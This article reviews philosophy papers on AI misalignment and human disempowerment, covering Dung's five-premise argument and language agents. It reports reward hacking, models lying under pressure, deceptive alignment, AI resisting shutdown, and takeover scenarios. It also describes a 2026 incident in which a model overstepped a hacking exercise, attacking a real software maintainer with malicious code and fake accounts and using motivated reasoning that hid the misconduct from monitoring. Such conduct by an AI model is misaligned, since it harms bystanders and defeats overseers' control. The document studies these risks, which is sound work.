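# Philosophy papers in Synthese and AI &amp; Society on AI misalignment and human disempowerment

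## The three papers and what they mean by alignment

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. Everyday failures include chatbots that insult people or confidently state falsehoods. Some researchers also fear that a very capable system with the wrong goals could permanently take control of the future from humanity. Three philosophy papers published in Springer journals in 2023 and 2024 assess how likely this is, based on the AI systems of the time, chiefly language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4.

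In the earliest paper, and the only optimistic one, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that language agents make a loss of control much less likely. They use the term for programs that repeatedly call a language model and store their goals, beliefs and plans as readable sentences. Their paper, *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, appeared online in *AI & Society* on 19 August 2023. Leonard Dung (2023), a philosopher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, is more pessimistic. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, published in *Synthese* on 26 October 2023, he argues that existing systems are already sometimes misaligned and that stronger ones will be harder to align. Dung (2025) goes further in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, where he concludes from five premises that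 AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. This paper belongs to a 2025 issue of *AI & Society* but was online by 16 April 2024, when Chris Leong (2024) linked to it on a discussion forum.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first wrote their paper for a prize contest. In March 2023 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views on AI. Jason Schukraft and Peter Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, set two questions. One was how likely it is that, if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, there will be an existential catastrophe "due to loss of control over an AGI system". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that question and keep its framing. The forum listing *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* dates their entry to 29 May 2023, two days before the deadline. Schukraft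 (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, names six winners from 135 submissions, and the paper is not among them. Both philosophers held fellowships at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation they name as their funder.

*Synthese* received Dung's manuscript on 22 May 2023, a week before that contest entry was posted, so the two sides were writing at the same time. Neither cites the other. The closest connection is a note in the disempowerment paper, where Dung mentions language agents as a sign that developers have reasons to build AI that acts on its own.

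Dung also explains why he thought the extreme conclusion needed a journal article. Prominent people had warned about AI, but the supporting arguments were mostly in blog posts, internet forums and think-tank reports. Dung values that work and names writings by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra as particular inspirations. But he thinks the arguments were seldom explicit enough for a critical reader to test step by step. He also thinks critics had no canonical version to attack and little professional reason to try, since academia does not reward careful objections to blog posts. He judges the resulting criticism to be poor on average. He therefore numbers his premises, so that a sceptic can say which one is false and a reader who doubts them all a little can assign a probability to each.

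### The basic worry

The harm at issue is an existential catastrophe, an outcome that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Dung focuses on permanent disempowerment, meaning any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. This could take the form of extinction, or humans could survive roughly as chimpanzees do now. Humans decide where and how chimpanzees live, and chimpanzees have almost no influence on those decisions. Dung adds in a note that the AI systems must actually use their power over people, not merely have it.

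Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish misalignment catastrophes, in which humans lose control of an AGI, from malicious actor catastrophes, in which humans use an AGI to cause the disaster deliberately. Their paper concerns only loss of control, and Kirk-Giannini later repeated this limit in reply to a critic who had raised the danger of misuse. Dung's main argument also concerns misalignment, but he notes that some people might deliberately release a hostile system, so he treats his argument as giving only a lower bound on the total risk.

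Dung reconstructs the standard explanation of why a machine would end up in conflict with humanity from two claims in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any set of final goals, with a few exceptions. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are, and does not imply wisdom or decency. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is one, because a system that no longer exists cannot work towards anything. Power and resources are others, because they make success more likely at almost any task.

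If orthogonality holds, there is no guarantee that a brilliant system would see for itself which goals are reasonable. Instrumental convergence adds a positive reason for alarm, because it implies that a system with nearly any unwanted goal would have an incentive to gather power and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. The *Synthese* paper states both theses without the defence and objections found in the disempowerment paper.

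Even together, the theses don't show that bad goals are probable, because orthogonality shows only that a capable system could have them. Both sides look for a reason to expect bad goals in the way developers train AI, and they describe two faults. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on a stand-in measure but fails the intended task, as when a boat-racing program circled for points instead of finishing the race. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training situations but differs from the intended goal in new ones. For example, one program learned to open chests where keys were scarce, then collected more keys than it needed where they were plentiful.

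Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term "reward misspecification", which refers to the faulty measure rather than the behaviour it produces, and note that other writers call the same phenomenon "reward hacking". They also use the chest-and-key case to raise the disturbing possibility that a machine confusing means with ends might come to seek power for its own sake. In the usual instrumental convergence argument, the machine seeks power as a means to something else.

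### Alignment as trying to do what the designers want

Dung defines an AI system as aligned when it tries to do what its designers want it to do. He stipulates this definition, which he considers useful for science and ethics, because no agreed one exists. The definition is not unusual. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses a similar one by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which also describes machines trying to do what we want, and adds in brackets "or what we ought to want them to do".

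The word "try" separates alignment from capability. Suppose a programmer writes a simple chess program that loses to mediocre players. The program aims at the right thing but is bad at it, so it is not misaligned. In the disempowerment paper, Dung gives the reverse case, in which he asks Magnus Carlsen, the chess grandmaster, to beat someone and Carlsen loses on purpose. Carlsen is able to win but is misaligned with the request. Bad results alone therefore do not prove misalignment. To show that an existing system is misaligned, one must first rule out incompetence, and much of the *Synthese* paper is devoted to doing so.

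Good results do not prove alignment either. A person may do what I want because they share my aim, or because I have some hold over them. Someone I coerce into helping me is not aligned with me, and Dung thinks the same could be true of a tightly restrained machine. He follows Bostrom in using "the control problem" for the wider task of making powerful AI behave well by its designers' standards. Alignment is one solution to it, and confinement or leverage might be others. Copying its designer's wishes word for word is also not enough to make a machine aligned. Two friends who each want the last piece of cake for themselves have, in a sense, the same desire, but it puts them in conflict.

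The definition doesn't require the designers' wishes to be good, so a machine that faithfully serves a murderous designer counts as aligned. Dung separates the question of whose values AI should serve, which Christiano sets aside, and calls it the ethical alignment problem. This makes alignment a technical property that researchers can look for without first settling ethics, though an aligned system may still be a terrible thing to have built.

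All of this assumes that a program can have goals. Dung adopts an undemanding view, in line with the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a goal when attributing that goal helps predict, understand or control its behaviour. Typically, the system aims for some state in many different situations and works back towards it after a disturbance. We predict a chess program better if we suppose it wants to capture the queen, and a language model better if we suppose it aims at accurate text completion. Dung adds that such goals are not only in the observer's mind, because the patterns in the behaviour are objective. His test for whether a goal matches the designers' wishes is just as informal. He asks whether they would be happy that the system seeks this kind of state.

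Little in this should trouble a reader who doubts that machines have minds, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are nearly as cautious. The abstract of their contest version states that language agents "have desires and beliefs", but the journal version says only that they "function as though" they do, and a note explains that the argument does not depend on real mental states. Dung's undemanding notion of a goal creates a problem, however. A thermostat comes close to having a goal in this sense, but it does not work out that seizing the power station would help it keep the room warm. The instrumental convergence thesis applies only to systems that reason about means over some length of time, and showing that a chatbot has a goal in Dennett's sense, even a wrong one, does not show that it is such a system. Dung replies in a note that current AI differs from full agents in degree and not in kind,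 which may be true, but the difference in degree is still large.

It is also unclear how much mismatch makes a system misaligned. The disempowerment paper draws a sharp line, so that any model that is not aligned is misaligned. In the *Synthese* paper, Dung treats misalignment as a matter of degree and observes that ChatGPT would be more misaligned if it tried to get as much negative feedback as possible. The two views are compatible if any shortfall counts as some misalignment. That reading makes it easy to believe that some powerful system will be misaligned, but correspondingly harder to believe that a system will turn on humanity just because it is misaligned.

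### Alignment as not seeking power

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's central term is "fully aligned", which they apply to an AI system when the chance that it will seek power is acceptably low. The definition covers only conduct that could end in a loss of control, and doesn't mention the designers' wishes or the system's goals. A fully aligned system can still have a small chance of seeking power, but they give no figure for what is acceptable. They borrow the structure of Carlsmith's analysis of the risk, and their summary of it uses the same standard.

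Applied to particular cases, the two definitions come apart in both directions.

| Case | Dung's definition | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program tries to win and plays badly | Aligned | Fully aligned |
| A chatbot makes offensive remarks its designers do not want, and never seeks power | Misaligned | Fully aligned |
| A capable system has unwanted goals, but reliable restraints keep it from seeking power | Misaligned | Fully aligned, on the letter of the definition |
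| A system seizes power because its designers want it to | Aligned | Not fully aligned |

The restrained system shows how much the choice of definition matters. Dung carefully distinguishes alignment from control, and a behavioural definition combines them again. That is reasonable if the only question is whether humans will lose control, but it would mislead anyone who took "fully aligned" to describe the system's goals.

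The offensive chatbot is the most important case for comparing the papers. Dung's argument that ChatGPT is misaligned is compatible with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that language agents will be easier to align, because they don't claim that the agents will be polite or truthful. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) sets out the usual argument in two separate steps: some capable systems will develop misaligned goals, and some of those systems will then seek power. Dung's use of "misaligned" concerns the first step, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's use of "align" concerns the second. Dung needs a further premise to get from misaligned AI to AI that tries to disempower humanity, and the two sides disagree more about that step than about present chatbots.

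Both papers discuss the boat-racing program, which no one suspects of seeking power. Dung counts it as a case of misalignment, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can use it only to illustrate a fault in training that might lead to power-seeking in a stronger system.

Avoiding power-seeking may not be enough to keep humans in charge, either. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi quotes researchers who argue that even an incremental rise in AI capabilities, "without any coordinated power-seeking", carries a substantial risk of eventual disempowerment. They reason that machines would become more competitive than people in almost every social role. If they are right, a world of fully aligned systems could still end in the condition Dung fears.

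### Three meanings of AGI, and a fourth

The meaning of AGI also shifts, even between Dung's own papers. In *Synthese*, Dung uses the term for a system that beats humans in some strategically important domains, such as planning, persuasion, hacking or science, and has notable competence in many others. In the disempowerment paper, an AGI surpasses humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities. The *Synthese* definition is closer to what he now calls "powerful AI", which surpasses humans in some domains that confer power. Superintelligence is more capable than either powerful AI or AGI, exceeding human abilities about as far as ours exceed those of dogs. The change matters because he holds that many kinds of powerful AI could disempower humanity, even without AGI in the stricter sense.

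Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think of an AGI as an agent that can make and effectively pursue complex long-term plans with a wide range of goals. This definition sets no human benchmark, so a persistent, versatile planner might qualify while remaining worse than people at many tasks. It would then fall short of AGI as the disempowerment paper defines it. For the contest, Schukraft and Favaloro defined AGI in economic terms, as roughly AI that developers can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. A probability of catastrophe "given AGI" is therefore conditional on a different event under each definition, and a low probability for capable planners does not contradict a high one for machines that outdo humans at almost everything.

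## Whether current AI systems are misaligned, and what that implies for stronger ones

In the *Synthese* paper, Dung starts with a chatbot and a program that plays a video game, both of which did things their designers did not want. He argues that neither failed for lack of ability, uses the two cases to identify five general features of misalignment, and asks what those features imply for AGI as the paper defines it.

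### A chatbot and a racing boat

The chatbot is ChatGPT as it stood in January 2023. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next word in a vast amount of human text, which includes many falsehoods and prejudices. People then ranked alternative answers, and the model was trained to produce the kinds they ranked highly. OpenAI wanted this to make the answers helpful, honest and harmless, and it did improve them. But ChatGPT still confidently stated falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination, and in one case insisted that 47 is larger than 64. Users could also get racist or homophobic remarks, or instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, by asking it to pretend.

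The game-playing program comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns through trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward was the game score. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would still finish the race. Instead the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) traced the fault to the reward, because the points for targets had made circling the best policy. An agent that was better at collecting points would therefore still not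 have headed for the finish line.

### Telling misalignment from incompetence

Bad behaviour counts as misalignment only if the system could have done better and was not trying to. OpenAI's researchers had already drawn this distinction in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), their paper on the programming model Codex. If a user's code contained subtle mistakes, Codex might continue it with code that looked good but was wrong, because it was trained to produce text resembling its training data. The researchers called this an alignment failure because Codex was capable of being more helpful. Dung has to show the same for his two cases, and he offers three reasons.

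He first argues that writing without racial prejudice seems no harder than writing fluently, and that joining a boat race is easier than finding the exact loop that scores higher than any normal run. His evidence is that humans can easily avoid offensive speech and take part in the race, but often can't match the machines' fluency or score.

This is convincing for the boat, but hallucination is harder to fit in, because telling the truth takes knowledge that fluent writing does not. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model would produce errors even if its training text contained none. The paper turns a language model into a classifier that labels statements as valid or erroneous, and proves that the model's rate of false output is roughly at least twice the classifier's error rate. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a classifier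 could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, and changing its goal would not supply the missing dates.

How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A child could do better, but the task is harder for the model because it receives the word in chunks of several letters. ChatGPT's mistake about 47 and 64 may also have been a failure of ability.

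A better argument for calling hallucination misalignment is that a model can admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly, a guess on these benchmarks scores *p* points on average and an admission of ignorance scores nothing, so a guess with any chance of being right is the better choice. If each wrong answer lost nine points, a guess would score *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. Developers who optimise for the usual benchmarks therefore encourage bluffing, and on this account hallucination is partly the same problem as CoastRunners, with test scores in place of targets.

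Results for Qwen3-32B in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) fit that explanation. The model answered questions beyond its ability in 20 percent of cases and declined questions it could have answered in only 3.4 percent. However, the paper attributes the imbalance to overestimation, and a system that misjudges what it knows arguably lacks an ability.

Dung also observes that less capable systems sometimes behave better. A large language model can pick up subtle stereotypes that a small one misses, and an agent not capable enough to find the lagoon might just race. A lack of capability can't explain bad behaviour that extra capability causes.

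Falsehoods once seemed to follow this pattern. On TruthfulQA, a test built around plausible misconceptions, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more of the misconceptions. Still larger models reversed the trend, as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark*. Even a lasting trend would not have settled the matter, since a stronger model may do worse because it faces a harder task. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no ability in Māori can simply answer "I don't know", whereas a model with some ability has to estimate whether it has enough to answer correctly.

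The comparison works better for lying. Ren and colleagues asked models about a fact both neutrally and under pressure to state something else, and counted a lie when the two answers conflicted. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Hallucination differs from lying because it need not contradict anything the model would say elsewhere.

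*No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether agents use relevant hints in their surroundings and ignore unrelated instructions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 performed similarly on a standard benchmark, solving 73 and 70 percent of tasks, but scored 23 and 72 percent on this test. GPT-5.5 used the hints better than any other model but also carried out the unrelated instructions, so its low score was evidently not due to a general lack of skill.

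Finally, Dung notes that small changes to a prompt can improve the answer. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, did better at reasoning and mathematics when prompted to think step by step, and ChatGPT wrote better when users told it that it was an excellent writer. He infers that the systems already had the knowledge but had not been trying to use it.

That inference is too quick for step-by-step prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly by spelling the word out. Writing out the steps adds to what the system can do, as pencil and paper would for a person, and need not change what it is trying to do. Telling ChatGPT that it writes well doesn't add to its abilities in this way, so it is better evidence. Prompts have a mixed record of reducing hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give one author's birthday only if it knew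 the date, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

In a note, Dung mentions further evidence that applies better to hallucination. Some studies suggest that language models' internal states track the truth more closely than their answers do. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) likewise cites findings that larger models are reasonably good at judging their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If a model has an internal signal that its answer may be false and still states it confidently, a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the hallucination.

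Dung rejects the objection that ChatGPT was aligned because it tried to please human raters, as OpenAI had trained it to do. He answers that OpenAI used the ratings only as a means to get helpful, honest and harmless text. He also concedes that capability and alignment sometimes cannot be separated cleanly. A model may be too weak to infer from its feedback what raters would reward in a new situation, and so fall back on predicting text. More capability would fix this, but he still calls it an alignment failure "in some sense", because text prediction was never the designers' goal. This concession makes hallucination at best a mixed case of misalignment, though the boat remains a clear one.

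Later measurements also find a mixture. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) studied how well models identify the task a user actually wants done. On two sets of tasks, capability explained 43 and 50 percent of the differences between models, and a component independent of capability explained 39 percent on both. Researchers now check directly whether a model that appears misaligned has instead lost capability. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) warns that "a damaged model can read as misaligned on any evaluation", and reports that when training on false claims made a model misaligned, its general knowledge score stayed within about one point of its earlier level. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) flags a retrained model if its capability score falls more than five points below the original's.

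### Five features from two cases

Dung draws five lessons about misalignment. First, it can be hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect. OpenAI did not foresee its game-playing agent's behavior in the lagoon, and a casual user could take ChatGPT for a reliable source. Second, it can be hard to remedy, since human ratings reduced ChatGPT's faults without removing them. Third, it does not depend on one training method, since it has appeared with text prediction, human feedback and reinforcement learning in a game. Fourth, it tends to make a system less useful. Fifth, some degree of misalignment is the default outcome of machine learning, because designers usually need many rounds of trial and error to get the goals right.

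Dung grants that his two cases are not exhaustive and that both involve deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A bigger problem is that he chose them because they went wrong. They can show that misalignment is possible and that it can surprise competent designers, but not how often it happens, and a claim about the default outcome depends on that frequency. Dung also argues more generally that avoiding misaligned behaviour takes a close or perfect match between a system's goals and its designers' intentions. This supports the claim only if every small mismatch counts as misalignment, including harmless ones.

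The boat is also weak evidence that misalignment is hard to remedy, because OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. Hallucination is stronger evidence, because it was still present in the latest models when Kalai and colleagues wrote in September 2025, more than two and a half years after the ChatGPT that Dung describes.

### The step to AGI

Dung first gives two reasons why the risk might be lower with AGI. Misaligned systems are less useful, and a misaligned AGI would be far more dangerous than a rude chatbot, so developers would have strong reasons not to release one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly predicted in 2023 that there would be "huge pressures to get rid of unaligned AI systems" from customers and regulators (quoted in Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*). Dung's second reason is that more capable systems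 might learn more from human feedback and apply it more reliably in new situations.

But he expects detection to get harder. If an AGI writes scientific papers we can't understand, we may be unable to tell whether it is advancing knowledge or hallucinating. He also expects reward hacking to get worse, because a more capable system finds more ways to score well without doing the job. This is more likely on important real-world tasks, which involve several conflicting aims that are hard to measure. An army, for example, wants to win a war, but also to respect human rights and spare civilians. Human feedback can also be exploited because it rewards what raters believe to be true. A system able to influence their beliefs could plant a falsehood and then earn approval for repeating it.

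Other dangers appear only with very capable systems. Designers today correct a misaligned system or switch it off. An AGI with the wrong goals would have an incentive to resist either step, as the instrumental convergence thesis implies, and it might succeed. Designers could then no longer safely rely on trial and error, their usual remedy.

Dung also expects such systems to develop situational awareness, meaning that they would understand that they are trained AI systems, how their training works and what their designers intend. Training should encourage this understanding because it helps a system earn reward. A system with situational awareness and unwanted goals could then work out that it should behave well for as long as humans can punish or change it, and act on its real goals once they cannot. This behaviour, called deceptive alignment, would also weaken the market pressure LeCun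 describes, because a deceptive system would seem useful and safe to those deciding whether to release it.

A reviewer for the journal suggested that an AGI might be easier to align because it could recognise its own bad goals and revise them, as people sometimes do. Dung does not settle the point, but refers to a published reply by Olle Häggström that he broadly accepts. He concludes that if we develop AGI in the next few decades, aligning it might be very difficult.

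Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) challenge the extrapolation in a different way in *The Hot Mess of AI*, though they were not replying to Dung. They ask whether stronger models will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and split the errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. They therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a misaligned goal.

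If Hägele and colleagues are right, an AGI that patiently conceals its aims is less likely than Dung supposes, but his concern about reward hacking still applies. They believe their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that where developers specify the objective badly, consistent error would become the main kind of error as models improve. A more capable CoastRunners player, for example, would circle more reliably instead of finishing the race.

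### The replayed attack

An incident in July 2026 allows a test on much stronger systems than those Dung considered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

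Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that mistake explained the attack. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. They added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary from just before the attack, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

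With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still kept attacking in all 25 samples. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in most samples but continued in three of 25. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people, though for some of them this gap between answers and behavior nearly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

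This is better evidence than Dung's step-by-step prompts, because a question about harm doesn't help the model do the task. It shows that Mythos 5 could reach the right judgement from the information it had. A defender of the incapacity explanation could still say that answering a question is easier than thinking to ask it during a long task. Models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model.

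The pattern of mistakes makes that defence less plausible. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about the maintainer. In one, the model treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as proof that the maintainer was not real. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured whatever conclusions help to complete a task, though they admit their evidence about the cause is indirect. Such reasoning also fits Dung's warning about detection. In a similar incident, Anthropic's monitoring software would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

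It is less clear whether such faults are hard to remedy. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, but the company's later models did so in 1 percent or fewer, and Opus 5.5 never did. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

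Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the fall at Anthropic means that the newer models have better goals or that they are better at recognising a test, because these models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Recognising a test is part of what Dung means by situational awareness. It is not enough for deceptive alignment, which would require a model to behave well under test because it intends to act differently later.

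## Dung's five-premise argument for human disempowerment by 2100

The *Synthese* paper stops at the claim that aligning AGI might be very difficult. In the disempowerment paper, Dung tries to get from there to a catastrophe with a date, in five steps:

- P1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
- P2. If humanity is able to build such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.
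- P3. If someone builds such AI by 2100, some of it will be misaligned.
- P4. If misaligned AI with this capability exists by 2100, some such AI will try to disempower humanity permanently.
- P5. If such AI tries, humanity will permanently lose control of its future by 2100.

The argument is valid. P1 meets the condition in P2, P1 and P2 together meet the condition in P3, and the remaining premises follow the same pattern. Anyone who accepts all five premises must therefore accept that AI will disempower humanity by 2100.

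Dung also invites readers to treat the argument as a calculation. Since the premises entail the conclusion, the conclusion is at least as probable as the premises are jointly. It may be more probable, because humanity could lose control in some way the argument leaves out, such as deliberate misuse. To get the joint probability, a reader multiplies five numbers, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. With figures chosen purely for illustration:

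0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.24

The probability at each step should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. On these figures, the overall chance that someone builds misaligned AI of this kind is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.5, which already includes the doubts about P1 and P2. Multiplying the overall chances from each step would count the same doubts several times and give a result below 2 percent.

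If the five factors were equal, each would have to exceed 0.87 for their product to pass one half. Dung often defends the premises more modestly than that, and he asks readers only to place "a significant probability" on P1. He makes a better case that disempowerment is a serious risk than that it will happen.

### Whether AI could win (P1 and P5)

In this argument, AI is "capable" of disempowering humanity only if an attempt would succeed. A fair chance of success is not enough. This makes P5 almost true by definition, except that a system might start before 2100 and finish afterwards. It also means that any doubt about whether AI could overpower humanity is a doubt about P1.

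Dung observes that humans control other mammals because of our superior cognitive abilities. He thinks something superior to us in enough important domains could control us in the same way. AI would have other advantages too. It doesn't tire, it can communicate almost instantly, and anyone with the computing power to train a powerful model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. People might also connect it to the internet, where it could spread copies of itself, or put it in charge of vital infrastructure.

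A forum commenter called titotal objected that an AI could be very capable without being certain to conquer all of humanity, and that Dung doesn't describe how the first would lead to the second. The objection is fair, given how Dung defines "capable".

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, examines how much power AI would need to disempower humans, without discussing Dung. He separates the power to do things from power over others. AI could gain a lot of the first kind without anyone losing out, much as a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while patients gain healthy years. Bales then distinguishes three losses people could suffer: AI might control them illegitimately, deprive them of the means to build good lives, or leave them with no say in how civilisation develops. One of these losses can occur without the others. For example, humans might flourish on Earth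 while AI ran the rest of the galaxy.

Dung's single term loosely covers all of this. Matthew Barnett, another forum commenter, complained that it could include a future in which people receive less than 1 percent of world income but live well. Dung answered that he had meant something closer to perpetual oppression or extinction. That is the radical end of Bales's range, and Bales argues that only extremely strong AI would bring it about. The systems would have to be much more capable than humans, and the case is clearest if their goals are so large in scale that no amount of resources satisfies them. Bales considers the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative.

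Dung bases the 2100 date on scaling. Language models had kept improving as developers increased their size, training data and computing power, and he knew of no important ability that had failed to improve. He cites Cotra's projection that the computing power available for the largest training runs will grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100, or roughly 36 percent a year on average.

One objection is that deep learning lacks some crucial ingredient, such as causal understanding or the ability to learn from little data. Dung replied in 2024 that language models already showed versions of most such abilities, and that sceptics should say exactly what is missing. The other objection is that a nuclear war or similar disaster could halt technological progress. Dung doesn't rebut this, but tells readers to lower their probability for P1 by however likely they think such a disaster is.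 None of this supplies the step that titotal says is missing, since steady improvement doesn't show that a system could defeat humanity.

### Whether anyone would stop it (P2)

P2 can be true even if nobody wants dangerous AI. Companies want to automate work and states want military advantage, so both have reasons to build the most powerful AI they can. Dung adds that the number of possible builders will grow, because new algorithms are hard to keep secret and computing power gets cheaper. Many states and companies, and eventually small groups, may later be able to build what only a leading laboratory can build today. This makes it more likely that at least one builder will be reckless or badly informed.

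To the objection that countries have managed to restrain nuclear weapons, Dung replies that states have used them in war, have come close to using them again, and have spread them to more countries despite agreements. He also thinks AI is harder to restrain, because nuclear weapons require large, visible projects, do nothing for economic growth, and are dangerous in everyone's view. Another objection is that no one would knowingly build something likely to destroy them. Dung answers that people disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a builder who underestimates the risk may go ahead against their own interests.

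Another objection is that a weaker system might try to take over, fail, and frighten people into stopping. Dung replies that the incentives and rival builders would remain, and that a clever system might wait until it was sure of winning. He also thinks a useful warning is less likely if progress comes in sudden jumps. Even if a warning brought restraint, it would have to last until 2100 to make P2 false.

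### One misaligned system is enough (P3)

P3 is true if even one system with the required capability is misaligned, however many others are aligned. Dung thinks it is hard to specify what humans care about, which is too varied and inconsistent to list, and hard to get a system to pursue it in situations unlike its training. Since trial and error would no longer be safe, every builder would have to succeed at the first attempt.

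But whether a system is "capable" depends on who opposes it. A misaligned system that could overpower humanity if it were the only one of its kind might fail against thousands of equally able systems defending people. If it did fail, it would not be capable in Dung's sense or count towards P3. Barnett argued similarly on the forum that inventing a gun doesn't make you very powerful if everyone else can have one too. Having more builders therefore raises the chance that someone builds a misaligned system, but it may also make it harder for any one system to overpower humanity.

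In the paper, Dung discusses only the hope that an early aligned system could police the rest. He answers that this would require alignment to be fairly easy, its methods to carry over from weaker systems, the first builder to be responsible, and one of the first systems to be able to stop the others. Barnett's version requires only that many systems have a stake in preventing a takeover. Dung called these "very good points" and replied that every later system would still have to be aligned or stopped, which depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Nobody knows that yet, and a reader's estimate for P3 should reflect that uncertainty.

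Some philosophers doubt that a very intelligent system could have terrible goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, reconstruct the usual case for existential risk from two claims: that superintelligence is possible and would escape human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept orthogonality if intelligence means only skill at reaching given goals. But they argue that a system that surpasses humans generally should also be able to ask whether a goal is worth having, as humans do.

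In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal is different from having a motive to change it. A system that wants only paperclips can see that giving up this goal would lead to fewer paperclips. It might write excellent ethics papers without being motivated to act on them. Dung admits that people revise their goals, but suggests that they may not revise their most basic drives and that machines may differ from people in this respect.

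Dung also responds to an argument from metaethics set out by Olle Häggström. If there are knowable moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate, it would act on them. Dung replies that the second condition concerns what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't rule out a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. A defender of that condition would conclude that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

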